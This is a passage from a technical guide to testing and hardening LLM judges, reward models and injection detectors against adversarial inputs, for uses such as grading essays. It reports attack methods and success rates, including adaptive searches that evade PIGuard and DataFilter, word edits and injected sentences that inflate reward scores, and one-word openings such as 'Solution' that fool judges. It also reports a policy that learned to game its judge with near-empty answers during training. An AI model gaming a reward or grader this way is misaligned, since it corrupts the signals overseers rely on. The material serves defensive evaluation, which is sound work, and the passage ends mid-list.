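| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, but the search still succeeded 71% of the time. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by almost half. PromptGuard did little harm to ordinary tasks but didn't protect the agent much. The query counts leave out cases where the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed, especially against PIGuard.

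Against the agent running GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a detector, so it could not show whether any detector helped. The search succeeded 75% of the time with no detector, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard.

Many of the successful texts showed no obvious intention to override the user's instructions. According to Nasr and colleagues, the detectors could not have caught these without flagging many more harmless texts. They accept that detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attempts, so they are useful as one part of a defence. PIGuard's result on the fixed attack supports this. If most cheats on a grading platform copy the same command from a website, a detector could stop nearly all of them. The operator still has to decide whether that is worth the false alarms, and cannot rely on the detector to stop a student who is willing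 to experiment.

### DataFilter's two adaptive tests

Some filters use a language model to delete suspect passages and pass on the rest. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for software agents. DataFilter reads the user's request and the outside material, then copies out the material without any instructions that don't belong there. Its developers trained it on ordinary texts into which they had inserted a request from another example, and on untouched texts, which it had to copy exactly.

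DataFilter reads the user's request and tests whether a passage is an instruction unrelated to the task. A version that didn't see the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo by deleting all sentences that looked like instructions, including harmless ones. A similar filter in front of a judge might delete "Heat the solution to 60 degrees" from a student's lab report. Seeing the request doesn't help the filter catch a false claim or an impressive layout that earns undeserved marks, because neither is an instruction.

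On fixed attacks, DataFilter reduced average attack success across three benchmarks from over 40% to about 2%, while the system's performance on honest tasks fell by only about one percentage point. Filtering required less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds per task.

DataFilter's developers ran two kinds of adaptive test, with very different results. In one, they wrote messages designed to make the filter leave an instruction in place. These succeeded in at most 1% of cases on each of three tests, compared with 15.7% to 77.6% without the filter. In the other, they ran the search attack by Nasr and colleagues on AgentDojo. It succeeded 83% of the time with DataFilter, 93% with the best of the four other defences compared, and 100% with no defence.

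Both attacks used knowledge of the filter, so both count as adaptive. But the developers wrote their messages in advance and picked one at random for each case, while the search kept revising its texts based on the results. The tests also appear to have used different underlying models, which may explain a small part of the gap. If the developers had stopped after the handwritten messages, they could have truthfully reported that DataFilter withstands adaptive attacks.

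Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter does not stop the strongest attacks. They call the search attacker's knowledge of the system unrealistic but useful as a worst case. But they have published the filter's weights, so anyone can test attacks on a private copy.

### When paraphrasing improves bad work

A filter that tidies up the input does no harm with a chatbot or software agent, but it may remove what a scorer is supposed to measure. A student who writes "he don't has money" in a language essay should lose marks for grammar, but a paraphraser will probably change this to "he doesn't have money". The scorer then gives the student full marks for grammar that the paraphraser supplied, even though nobody has attacked the system.

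A paraphrasing filter can also improve the answer it restates. If a student writes that 17 × 6 = 112, a capable paraphraser may change it to 102. It may also fill in a missing step in a proof. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that an early version of DataFilter sometimes invented an ending for text that stopped abruptly. They reduced this by training it on such texts and rewarding exact copies. A general paraphraser has no such training, so a student who ran out of time could receive marks for a conclusion that the filter wrote.

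In reinforcement learning, the damage can build up. If the paraphraser corrects a policy's arithmetic before the reward model scores the text, right and wrong sums get the same reward, so training doesn't favour correct ones.

An ordinary attack test won't reveal that paraphrasing has narrowed the gap between weak and strong essays. Suppose teachers would give a weak essay 4 out of 10 and a strong one 8, but after paraphrasing the judge gives them 6 and 7.5. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 1.5. The attack success rate compares filtered scores with and without the attack, so the weak essay's two extra points appear in both and cancel out. The tester has to compare filtered scores with teachers' scores for the original essays, separately for weak and strong work. An average over all essays could hide the problem, because losses at the top offset gains at the bottom.

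Telling the paraphraser to keep all mistakes may help, but the operator needs to check that it does. Another option is to use the paraphrase only as a test. The judge marks both versions, the student keeps the mark for the original, and a teacher reviews any answer whose mark falls sharply after paraphrasing. If an odd string raises an answer from 5 to 9 and the paraphrase brings it back to 5, the answer goes to the teacher. The weak essay above would keep its 4. This method doubles the number of judge calls, and an attacker can still evade it with a text that scores well both before and after paraphrasing, so the adaptive test has to search for such texts.

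## Fine-tune the scorer on adversarial inputs

Adversarial fine-tuning changes the judge instead of the essay, so it can't correct a student's mistakes as a paraphrasing filter can. The developers work in rounds:

1. Attack the current scorer and keep the inputs it overrates.
2. Decide what score each of these inputs deserves, or which of two inputs should score higher.
3. Train the scorer on these inputs, mixed with ordinary examples.
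4. Attack the retrained scorer, and start again if the attack still succeeds.

The attacks need to target the current scorer because scorers differ in their weaknesses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that one leading reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. A second rewarded long responses with gibberish in the middle, and a third rewarded responses without punctuation. The second and third models come from Nvidia, but attacks built for one did not work on the other.

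Deciding the correct order is easy after one edit but gets harder as the edits add up. Tamber and colleagues edited a passage about trees until a reranker put it first for the query "is caffeine an narcotic". After 128 word swaps, the passage claimed that coffee puts people into a coma. This is a terrible answer, but it is no longer irrelevant, so a developer who labels it as irrelevant teaches the reranker something slightly wrong. Similarly, an attack on an image may visibly damage it and so lower the score it deserves.

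The ordinary examples in the third step stop the scorer from overcorrecting. *ARES*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues, repairs reward models that overrate harmful responses. It mixes the failures it finds with general preference data and with harmless requests that a chatbot should not refuse. Without those requests, the reward model could learn that refusing is always better. *ARES* also repairs the reward model before using it to train a policy, because otherwise the policy would learn from the same errors.

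### The training losses

Tamber and colleagues start from the usual loss for a scorer that ranks texts. If $x^+$ is the text that should win and $x^-$ the one that should lose, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(x^+)}}{e^{f(x^+)}+e^{f(x^-)}}.$$

The loss is close to zero when $x^+$ scores far above $x^-$ and grows when the order is wrong. For a reranker, the denominator covers one relevant passage and seven others. The researchers then add terms for robustness.

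One is a squared hinge penalty. If $x'$ is an altered version of a text $x$, the penalty is

$$w\,\max\big(0,\;f(x')-f(x)\big)^2,$$

where $w$ sets its weight. Suppose that a response scores 5.0 and an inserted sentence about an unrelated subject raises the score to 6.5. The penalty is $1.5^2w$, or $2.25w$. If the sentence lowers the score to 4.8, there is no penalty. A scorer that gave every text the same score would never pay this penalty, so the ranking loss has to stay in place alongside it.

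The researchers apply the penalty to several alterations, each made in a single step:

- simple edits, which insert, delete or swap characters or words
- gradient-guided swaps, which use the scorer's gradient to choose replacement tokens (a method called HotFlip)
- content injection, which inserts an unrelated sentence

For rerankers they also insert the search query into irrelevant passages. There the penalty applies if the altered passage outscores the relevant one.

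Another term works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts tokens. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so PGD works on them much as it does on images. Training starts from a small random change $\delta$ and takes one gradient step that makes the ranking loss $\mathcal{L}$ worse. If $e$ stands for the original embeddings, the scorer then learns from

$$\mathcal{L}(e)+\mathcal{L}(e+\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

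The altered embeddings don't have to correspond to real words, so the step takes little compute. But a scorer that resists these changes may still be vulnerable to changes an attacker can type.

Paraphrase matching penalises a difference in either direction between the scores of a text and its paraphrase $\tilde{x}$, by adding $w\,(f(\tilde{x})-f(x))^2$ to the loss. The researchers instructed the paraphrasing model to preserve errors. This matters as much here as in a filter, because a corrected paraphrase would teach the scorer to ignore mistakes. Paraphrase matching added little robustness, so the researchers left it out of their combined method, which perturbs the embeddings of every text and applies one of the other alterations, chosen at random.

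### Results for a reward model

The main test used a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Tamber and colleagues took 100 prompts from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, each with one chosen and three rejected responses. They had first removed every prompt on which any of their models already preferred a rejected response, so that existing errors would not count as successful attacks.

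Each attack edits a rejected response until it outscores the chosen one. It uses beam search, keeping 16 versions of the text at a time. At each step, the search makes 16 variants of each version, scores all 256 candidates, and keeps the best 16, which may include up to 8 from the previous step. It stops after 512 steps if no version has outscored the chosen response.

Besides simple edits and gradient-guided swaps, the researchers tried swaps proposed by a masked language model, which suggests words that fit the surrounding text. They had not trained the reward model against these swaps. In sentence injection, the researchers insert an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and count any rise in the score as a successful attack.

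| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, combined training | Mean steps, ordinary training | Mean steps, combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 93.3% | 62.7% | 97.9 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% | 93.8 | 272 |
| Masked-language-model swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% | 48.6 | 83.1 |
| Sentence injection | 2.33% | 0.03% | – | – |

Combined training only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary comparisons, from 63.3% to 62.9% averaged over two benchmarks, but a determined attacker still succeeded most of the time.

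These figures are for medium training strength, the setting with the lowest ranking loss on held-out data. Training against gradient-guided swaps alone, at the highest strength tested, did better on all three editing attacks, cutting success to 30.3% for simple edits, 42.0% for gradient-guided swaps and 89.7% for masked-language-model swaps, with an accuracy of 62.8%. Sentence injection still succeeded 1.04% of the time, so the combined method's advantage was its protection against injection. A developer should try several strengths before deciding which method is better.

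More ordinary data may help as much as adversarial training, but extra data and size do not reliably make a reward model harder to fool. Tamber and colleagues also attacked Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they know, no adversarial examples. Simple edits fooled the version built on the same small Llama model 57.3% of the time and gradient-guided swaps 68.3%, close to the results of combined training. The same attacks fooled the larger, 8-billion-parameter version 84.0% and 88.0% of the time.

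The sentence-injection rates are averages over unoptimised sentences, but an attacker could try 100 sentences and keep the best. If each had an independent 2.33% chance of raising the score, at least one would work about 90% of the time, compared with 3% of the time if each had a 0.03% chance. The real rates would differ because some responses are probably much easier to inflate than others, but combined training would still matter more than one would guess from the small percentages.

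### Why steps matter as well as success rates

With a large enough budget, nearly every attack succeeds, so the success rate becomes a poor measure of the defence. Combined training reduced the success of masked-language-model swaps by only 2.3 percentage points, but it raised the mean number of steps by 71%, from 48.6 to 83.1. At 256 candidates a step, the attacker had to score about 21,300 texts instead of about 12,400. That increase could matter a great deal to an attacker who pays for each query, though it hardly matters to one with a private copy of the scorer.

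A small budget causes the opposite problem. Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever, the model that fetches passages for a search engine, against simple edits and attacked it with two versions of the search:

| Search | Ordinary training | Training against simple edits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 candidates a step, up to 128 steps | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 256 candidates a step, up to 512 steps | 99.66% | 78.01% |

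A developer who ran only the smaller search would report that training had stopped almost nine out of ten attacks.

The mean number of steps is also hard to interpret, because every failed attack counts as 512 steps. For simple edits on the reward model, the mean excluding failures is about 68 steps with ordinary training and 136 with combined training. The rise in the overall mean from 97.9 to 276 therefore reflects both slower successes and more failures. Some failed attacks might have succeeded with more steps, so the overall mean is also a lower limit on the effort needed. Plotting the share of attacks that have succeeded by each step would show both effects.

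The 97.0% success rate for masked-language-model swaps may exaggerate the reward model's weakness. These swaps produce fairly readable text, and enough of them can change what a response says. In one of the paper's examples, a rejected response gave harmful instructions, but after 195 swaps it partly warned against following them, so a higher score was partly justified. People would have to compare a sample of the edited responses with the chosen ones to find out how often this happens.

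### Word edits and inserted content

Training against one kind of attack often fails to protect a scorer against another. The results for a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, show this most clearly. The figures are attack success rates at medium training strength:

| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-language-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
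| No attacks | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Content injection | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.20% |
| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.32% |

Training against injected content almost eliminated successful injections but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Training against edits left injection about as successful as before. Stronger training against simple edits cut their success rate to 30.2%, but injection still worked 23.4% of the time.

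The failure makes sense because a reranker trained on misspellings and swapped words learns to discount damaged text, while an inserted advertisement can be good English in a passage that is still relevant. The reranker has to learn to give the extra sentence no credit, and training on misspelled words doesn't teach that.

Transfer was better for reward models than for rerankers. Training against injected sentences reduced the success of simple edits from 93.3% to 85.0% and raised the mean number of steps from 97.9 to 163. Embedding perturbation gave a smaller improvement. So developers can't assume that results for rerankers will hold for reward models, although Tamber and colleagues treat both as the same kind of scorer.

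They also used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how consistently robustness improved as training strength increased. A value of 1 means that every increase in strength brought an improvement, however small, so the correlation can be high even when little robustness transfers between attacks. For reward models trained against gradient-guided swaps, the correlation with robustness to masked-language-model swaps was 0.72, but medium-strength training reduced the success rate of those swaps only from 99.3% to 97.0%.

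### Training a policy to find the attacks

Editing an existing response explores only texts near it. Bukharin and colleagues instead train a language model by reinforcement learning to write bad responses that the reward model likes. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to recognise bad responses. If $f$ is the reward model under attack and $g$ the second one, a response $x$ earns the attacking policy

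$$R(x)=\begin{cases} f(x)-\lambda\,g(x) & \text{if } f(x)>T,\\ f(x)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$T$ is the average score that $f$ gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt, and $C$ is set so that a response scoring below $T$ always gets a lower reward than one that reaches it. Both reward models are scaled so that their average score is 0. Suppose $T=0$ and $\lambda=10$. A response that scores 1 on $f$ and −2 on $g$ gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 3 on $f$ and 2 on $g$ gets −17. The policy therefore learns to produce responses that only $f$ overrates and to avoid ones that both models score highly, which may really be good.

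This also gives the developers labels without paying people to write them. They pair each successful attack with an ordinary response of above-average score and label the ordinary one as better. The labels depend on the assumption that disagreement between the two reward models signals a bad response. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in a simulation that treated a larger reward model's scores as the true quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for the attacking policy's responses but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. The researchers therefore keep only responses on which the models disagree far more than usual.

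Human annotators checked 50 pairs for each method and model and mostly agreed with the labels. They confirmed 100% of the attacks on Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% on Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% on its 340-billion-parameter model. LLM judges were less consistent. For the 70-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% of the attacks and Llama 405B only 24%. The researchers note that the attacks may fool the judges too. A developer who used Llama 405B to choose training examples would have discarded most of the useful ones.

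Each round adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than 1,000 pairs made policies trained with the reward model worse, possibly because the attacks resemble each other and the reward model overfits to them. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

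The reward models that survived two rounds of Adv-RM had resisted only one search method. Adv-RM tends to miss bad responses that both reward models overrate, because the attacking policy gets little reward for them. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes a search called TOMPA that uses only the score from the reward model under attack and finds high-scoring text that isn't language. Tamber and colleagues note that the Adv-RM study did not test its retrained models against standard attacks. A developer could run TOMPA or a standard attack after the last round of Adv-RM.

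### Effects on reinforcement learning

A more robust reward model should also be harder for a policy to exploit during RLHF. Bukharin and colleagues trained policies with different reward models and found that responses stayed better than the starting model's for two to three times as many steps with Adv-RM as with ordinary training. In the simulation, peak quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that training was less likely to go wrong if it ran too long. RRM, a simpler method that adds responses to unrelated prompts as training examples, was also competitive, but its results were less stable.

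Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an ordinary reward model and with robust reward models, which had received combined training. They then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. The policies trained with robust reward models were ahead by 0.07 or 0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2, depending on how strongly training penalised drift from the starting model. They won about 46% of comparisons, lost between 39% and 43%, and tied the rest.

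The margins are statistically significant but modest. For comparison, RLHF with the ordinary reward model beat no RLHF by 0.29 and 0.21. The policies also drifted less from the starting model, which fits the claim that they exploited the reward model less. But Gemini is an LLM judge and may share some of the reward models' weaknesses, so human comparisons would be better evidence.

A reward model's accuracy at ranking held-out responses did not predict how well the policy trained with it performed. The reward model trained at high strength was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, but its policy did about as well as the policy from the medium-strength model. A developer who chose reward models only by benchmark scores could have rejected the high-strength model.

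### Answers with nothing in them

A policy can exploit a judge without any elaborate search. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a policy whose responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while it was being trained to solve problems. It had learned to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was supposed to check whether each response matched a reference answer, but it kept accepting these openings as correct.

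The researchers then tested ten such responses on many judges, using mathematical and general questions from five datasets. The ten included a blank space, a full stop, a colon, and the word for "solution" in several languages. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is an error. The table gives the share accepted, first averaged over all responses and datasets and then for the worst combination of the two:

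| Judge | Average | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it as wrong. A typical example is a statement that the solver needs to find two sets and their intersection. None of the ten test responses appeared among these sentences, so the retrained judge had to generalise from one kind of empty opening to another. It still agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.91 when trained without the truncated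 answers.

The last three rows show that most of the drop in the average, from 12.6% to 1.1%, came with ordinary fine-tuning without the truncated answers, although the fine-tuned judges also used a different prompt. Adding the truncated answers mattered more for the worst case, which is the more important figure in reinforcement learning because a single response that fools the judge is enough for a policy to exploit.

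Changes to the judge's instructions gave mixed results. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, cut the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's error rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote of five raised the smaller Qwen model's average error rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

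### Fixed attacks and attacks made during training

Zhao and colleagues built their 20,000 examples once, before training began. This takes little work, and it was effective against a narrow weakness that is easy to describe. But the ten test responses were also fixed, so the near-zero rates don't show how well the retrained judge would resist an attacker who searches for new ones. The researchers did find new ones that fool other judges. For example, "mental process", which they picked for its similarity to "Thought process:", fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of arithmetic questions. They also suggest studying phrases that usually come at the end of a solution, such as remarks about checking the work.

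Nasr and colleagues broke three defences that had trained language models on known attacks. They conclude that training on precomputed or weak attacks does not generalise to attackers who adapt. They argue that public attack collections are small and easy to overfit, while real attackers can always write something new. In their view, meaningful robustness has come only from optimising attacks inside the training loop, so that each attack targets the current model. Even then, the robustness covers only the kinds of attack that the training searched for.

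Their experiments concerned chatbots and software agents, but the results for scorers fit this conclusion fairly well. Adv-RM searches for new attacks after each round, and eventually its search stopped finding attacks that worked. Tamber and colleagues used only one step each to generate gradient-guided swaps and embedding changes during training, but tested their reward model against searches of up to 512 steps. Longer searches during training might make it more robust, but they would take a lot of compute. Combined training of the small reward model took about nine hours on four H100 GPUs, and testing it against gradient-guided swaps took 24 hours on one.

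Developers can't train on every kind of attack, so it makes sense to keep at least one out of training and use it only for testing. For the reward model, the held-out attack was masked-language-model swaps, which succeeded 97.0% of the time. Even if some of those successes were deserved, that rate is probably a better guide to what a new attacker could achieve than the 62.7% for simple edits, which the reward model had been trained against.

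## Check that the attack was strong enough

If an attack on a filtered judge succeeds on 5% of essays, the judge may be robust or the attack may be poor, and the tester can't tell which from the success rate alone. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022) compares a robustness claim to a theorem and the test behind it to a proof. Mathematicians reject a proof once someone finds a mistake in it, even if nobody has shown that the theorem is false. By the same standard, critics who find a flaw in the attack should be able to reject the robustness claim without first breaking the defence.

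### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a defence look strong because the attack gets no useful gradients, even though inputs that fool the system still exist within the attacker's limits. The rounding filter described earlier masks gradients because its gradient is zero, but a move of 0.23 still raises the score. Fine-tuning can mask gradients too. Carlini and colleagues warn that a weak form of adversarial training can leave a model with gradients that point in unhelpful directions. A simple gradient attack then fails, but another search method may still find errors.

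k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues got past, was designed to mask gradients. Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers to the next, but in this defence it keeps only the $k$ largest and replaces the rest with zeros. If $k$ is 2 and the numbers are 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10, the next layer receives 0.90, 0.51, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third number to 0.52, the next layer receives 0.90, 0, 0.52 and 0 instead. Over many layers, these switches make the prediction change abruptly, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the prediction at nearby points.

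Images that fool the network still exist, and an attacker can search for them in other ways. Tramèr and colleagues list this defence among those where the choice of search method mattered. In some of their thirteen cases, searching with only the model's outputs worked better than using gradients. Their attacks used known techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They note that developers often reuse an attack that beat an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one.

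They also found attacks that optimised the wrong objective, so even a perfect search might have failed. Someone attacking an LLM judge could make this mistake by maximising the probability of a mark of 10. The search might raise that probability from 0.1% to 2% while the judge still gives the essay a 5 almost every time.

### Simple checks on the search

Some relationships between results should hold for any attack that works properly. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking several of them.

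An attack should succeed every time if there is no limit on how much it can change the input. Someone attacking an image classifier could swap the picture for one from another class, and someone attacking an essay judge could replace a weak essay with an excellent one. If the search for an attack still fails, the search is faulty. No real student has this freedom, but the check is only meant to test the search.

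Extra steps or a larger allowed change to the input should never lower the attack's success rate. If doubling the steps raises it, the original run was too short. On standard image tests, gradient attacks usually level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, while attacks without gradients may need over 100,000 queries.

An attacker with gradients can do everything an attacker without them can, so gradient attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones. The tester should compare the two on each input. If black-box search often succeeds where the gradient attack fails, the defence is probably masking gradients. Even random changes are worth trying, with at least 10,000 per input. The comparison is less useful for filters that make random choices, because these filters often defeat black-box search too.

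This check is also harder to interpret for text, where gradients are a poor guide. The reward model that Tamber and colleagues trained hardest against gradient-guided swaps appears to fail it, because those swaps fooled the model far less often than masked-language-model swaps, which need no gradients from it. But training also greatly reduced the success of simple edits, which need no gradients either and should have kept working if training had merely spoiled the gradients.

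It seems more likely that the reward model learned to distrust garbled text, which simple edits and gradient-guided swaps both produce. Masked-language-model swaps read more naturally. A tester could check this explanation by running the same search with random token swaps. If random swaps succeeded more often than gradient-guided ones, the gradients would be making the search worse.

### Automatic warnings

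Tramèr and colleagues broke several defences that came out after Carlini and colleagues had published their checklist. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, argue that developers neglect such advice because it is hard to apply, and offer six checks that a program can run:

| Problem | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the software returns an error | BPDA |
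| Unstable gradient | Tiny random changes to the input alter the attack's objective by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| The attack discards its best result | A successful input appears during the search, but the attack returns a failed one | Keep the best input |
| Too few steps | The last 10 steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more or larger steps |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | An input fools the simplified system but not the real one | Include the missing part |
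| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the objective |

It is easy to miss that an attack has discarded its best result. If an essay's score rises from 5 to 9 during a search and then falls to 6, an attack that returns the last version reports a gain of 1 instead of 4. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. Their example of an ignored defence is a test of JPEG compression in which the developers optimised the attack against a model without the compression.

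The two gradient checks don't apply to a text search that uses only scores, but the other four should work with small changes. Pintor and colleagues warn that a defence can pass all six and still fail against a stronger attack.

### Taking the system apart

If an attack fails on the whole system, the tester should run it on the parts. Take an invented platform with a detector, a paraphraser and a judge. The tester designs a new attack for each combination and measures how often it succeeds. Here are two possible sets of results:

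| Parts switched on | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 7% | 92% |
| Judge and paraphraser | 6% | 85% |
| Judge and detector | 5% | 6% |
| All three | 4% | 4% |

On platform A, the attack barely works even without a filter, so the 4% is no evidence that the filters help. On platform B, the attack works well until the tester switches on the detector. The detector may be good, or the search may be bad at avoiding it, and the tester should concentrate on finding out which.

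If a filter makes random choices, Carlini and colleagues suggest first testing the attack with those choices fixed to a single draw. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness. Once it succeeds, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall.

The equivalent check for a fine-tuned scorer is to attack the same model without the adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues did this, and their searches fooled the ordinary reward model over 90% of the time. This shows the searches can work, but not that they still work well after adversarial training has changed the scorer.

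### Planting a weakness

A more direct test is to give the defended system a known weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann and colleagues do this for image classifiers. They keep the whole network except its last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into a decision. Then, for each test picture, they:

1. make random altered versions, some well inside the allowed change and some exactly at its limit
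2. train a new last layer to put the original and the mildly altered versions in one class, and those at the limit in another
3. run the developers' attack on the new classifier and record whether it finds an allowed picture in the other class

Such a picture always exists because the researchers put it there. If the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, they skip that picture. They also try a random search with about as many attempts, since a weakness that could be found by luck would not test the attack.

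They applied this test to thirteen published defences, some of which are also among Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen. An attack passed if it found the planted weakness at least 95% of the time. The developers' attacks failed for eleven of the defences, and stronger attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of all thirteen.

In one case, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that part of the network kept updating during the attack. They fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found every planted weakness, and on the real defence it cut accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

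Detectors need an extra test because they are tuned for the original classifier and may reject very little once the last layer changes. An attack that ignores the detector could then pass the normal test. The researchers therefore also run a reversed test, in which the attack must find a picture that the detector flags. One published attack, which ignored the detector, scored 26% on the normal test and 63% on the reversed one. A new attack, whose pictures produced ordinary-looking activations in the network's inner layers, scored 99% and lowered the defence's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

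A planted weakness separates strong attacks from weak ones better when it is harder to find. On one defence, three attacks reduced accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the researchers made the planted weakness harder to find, the two weaker attacks found it less often, while the strongest still found it every time. The researchers recommend starting with a very hard version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. An attack fails the test if it can't reach that success rate on any version, or if random search does about as well.

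Passing the planted test doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation. EMPIR, also one of the thirteen defenses Tramèr and colleagues studied, passed despite a serious mistake. Its developers' attack pushed each picture away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of the correct label, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test couldn't reveal this because its classifier starts out right on every picture. A tester could make a similar mistake with a reward model by attacking pairs that the model already ranks in the wrong order.

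The method should work for many scorers. Tamber and colleagues' rerankers and reward models, for example, also end in a linear layer that produces the score. A tester could train a new linear layer to score heavily edited responses high and lightly edited ones low, with the filter in place throughout. If a paraphraser makes the two groups indistinguishable, the tester has to plant a weakness that survives paraphrasing.

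If a judge is available only through a public interface, the tester can add a known weakness with code that adjusts the judge's score. For example, the code might add one point for each place name in the paraphrased answer, up to three. Because the bonus grows gradually, a search can detect partial progress. If the search doesn't find the bonus within its usual budget, its failure to find a real weakness is poor evidence that the judge has none.

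### Plot success against budget

A small search budget can make a defense look much more effective than it is, as happened with the retriever in the previous section. Tamber and colleagues ran a smaller search that scored at most 8,192 versions of each passage and a larger one that scored up to 131,072. Adversarial training seemed to cut attack success by 63 percentage points with the smaller search, but by only 22 points with the larger one.

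Both figures for the benefit of training depend on the attacker's query budget, so neither is the true benefit. With no queries, both retrievers would have an attack success rate of 0%, and with enough queries both would probably approach 100%. The gap is largest somewhere in between, so a developer who reports only one budget can make the defence look better or worse by choosing which one to report.

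A graph of success against the number of queries avoids this problem. It should include the undefended system and extend far enough to show whether the curves level off. If each attack stops at its first success, the tester can draw the whole curve from one long run by recording how many queries each success took. If the curve is still rising at the end, the test stopped too soon. A curve that has levelled off is more reassuring, but the search may be stuck, as happened to the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues that ignored preprocessing.

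For images, Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the size of the change, and extending the graph until the success rate reaches 100%. A similar graph for essays could measure the change by the number of added words.

### Human testers

Simple algorithms break image defences far better than people can, but Nasr and colleagues report that expert humans regularly outperform automated attacks on language models. In their online competition, over 500 participants produced 265 and 178 successful attacks on the two defences that had let through as little as 1% of static attacks. People succeeded in every scenario used for the comparison with the static attack, which succeeded in none.

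This is the combined result of a large group, so it doesn't mean that any one person could defeat every scenario. But it affects how to interpret an automated search's failures. When Nasr and colleagues' search failed on 29% of cases protected by PIGuard, the detector may have been robust in those cases, or the search may have missed an attack that a person would have tried.

The operator of a grading platform could ask a few teachers and students to try to raise the marks of weak answers, showing them the mark after each attempt. Any tricks they find would also make good starting points for the automated search. People also need to check the successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked all of theirs by hand to make sure that the attacks had not exploited flaws in how the test counted success. For a scorer, this includes checking that the answer itself did not improve.

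### Report the cost as a cost

Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. This is their reply to the reasonable objection that no student will try 131,072 versions of an essay. They do accept defences that would take more computation to break than current technology can provide, as in cryptography. Carlini and colleagues likewise doubt that many realistic attackers could run an attack for 100 steps but not 1,000.

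Their position seems right for measuring robustness, because a low limit on the tester's budget makes any filter look good. But an operator also needs to know what an attack costs. If each query to a judge costs a tenth of a cent, a search of 131,072 versions costs about $131. That would deter most students from cheating on weekly homework, though perhaps not someone competing for a $10,000 prize. And if the search finds a text that works on any question, a thousand students could split the cost and pay about 13 cents each.

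The report can give the number of queries next to the success rate, for example, "the attack succeeds on 80% of essays, with a median of 20,000 queries per success." If the report said only that the filter "stops 90% of attacks" after a test limited to 1,000 queries, readers would not learn how many queries a successful attack takes. The report should also date the query count, since a better search or a leaked copy of the judge could reduce it sharply.

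## Compare filtering with fine-tuning on equal terms

A curve of attack success against queries describes one defended system. An operator choosing between a filter and adversarial fine-tuning needs results for both, from tests that differ only in the defence. A fair comparison meets five conditions:

- Both defences start from the same scorer, with the same weights.
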